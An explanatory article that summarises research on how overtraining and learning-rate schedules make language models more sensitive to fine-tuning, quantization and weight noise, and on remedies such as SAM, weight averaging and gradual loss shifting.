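Developers pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets to follow instructions or do a particular task. More pretraining usually improves the model before fine-tuning, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that it can make the fine-tuned model worse. The researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, which has a billion weights, from different stages of pretraining. After instruction training, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of reasoning.

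The copies came from a single pretraining run whose learning rate was falling, so later copies also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

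As training continues, sensitivity can rise enough that a model with noise added to its weights gets worse, even while the undisturbed model improves. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.20 to 3.10 and then to 3.05, while its Hessian trace rises from 100 to 200 and then to 400. Noise with a variance of 0.001 adds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 to the loss, for totals of 3.25, 3.20 and 3.25, so the noisy model is best at the middle stage. Larger disturbances move this turning point earlier. Springer and colleagues didn't see a turning point in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may come later in larger models.

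### Training length or learning rate?

Later studies attribute the sensitivity more to the learning rate than to the amount of text. Along a direction with curvature H, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηH. If H is above 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so the weights can't settle there. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 200 to 2,000. Curvature often rises to the limit during training, so a lower learning rate lets it rise further. The limit is only approximate for language models, because they are trained on random batches with algorithms such as Adam.

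Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the damage from rounding throughout the training of several public models. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage stayed roughly constant for most of the 11 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate. They also trained a model with 160 million weights on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and found similar damage after the final reduction in learning rate regardless of the number of tokens. They argue that the effect earlier researchers attributed to the quantity of data came mostly from the learning rate.

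Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern for fine-tuning. They measured sensitivity by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and computing the KL divergence between the original and disturbed predictions. They use this as a proxy for the largest curvature, but for small noise it equals half the noise variance times tr(F), so it measures average sensitivity. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, sensitivity was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. From that point, SmolLM3 also lost much more of its earlier ability during fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

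The final learning rate can't explain the results of Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, because it was zero in every run. Their longer runs did spend more steps at low learning rates, which may have had a similar effect. The amount of training text could also matter at higher ratios of text to model size. Watts and colleagues trained a model with 60 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per weight, and found that rounding did more damage after longer training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their model of 160 million weights on at most 625 tokens per weight.

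### Making pretrained models less sensitive

The best evidence that sensitivity itself causes this fragility comes from reducing it during pretraining. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either SAM or the standard AdamW. They then fine-tuned them to the same loss on a new task and measured how much their loss on the original text rose. For the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised that loss by about 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and 0.1 after SAM. SAM also helped when the models had equal losses before fine-tuning, so it wasn't simply acting like a shorter training run.

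The same models tolerated other disturbances better. After 24 billion tokens, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM, and SAM also reduced the damage from Gaussian noise. Raising the learning rate had similar benefits, even at ten times the value that gave the best original model. Shortening the final period in which the learning rate is lowered had similar benefits too. The original model was best when this period took up the last 20% of training, but the fine-tuned model was best at 5%, the shortest period tested.

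To reduce computation, they also tried using SAM only near the end of training. They trained two copies of a fully pretrained OLMo-2 model with a billion weights on another 50 billion tokens, one with SAM and one in the usual way. The SAM copy scored slightly lower on standard tests (42.9 compared with 43.2). But it lost 40% less performance when its weights were rounded to 4 bits and 31% less when it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. SAM gave no improvement after fine-tuning on texts about music.

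Watts and colleagues checked whether curvature explains these results by comparing the measured rise in loss with ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in weights from fine-tuning. The formula usually overestimated the rise, especially for models that had trained for longer. But curvature along the direction of fine-tuning was lower after SAM and after training with high learning rates, which supports the explanation.

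There are also ways to reduce the damage without changing the training algorithm. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several OLMo-2 models that had finished training on different data produced a model that rounding damaged less than any of the originals. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when fine-tuning shifts gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one, or includes some of the pretraining text. The damage therefore depends on how the weights change as well as on how sensitive the network is to those changes.

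Tiny disturbances can also matter during pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ at a sensitive stage of training barely affected the loss 200 steps later, but changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions and 16.2% of its benchmark answers. This sensitivity was concentrated in particular periods, and stabilising training during them reduced the changed predictions to 0.83% but raised the loss by 0.11. The paper calls this increase small, although it raises perplexity by about 12%.
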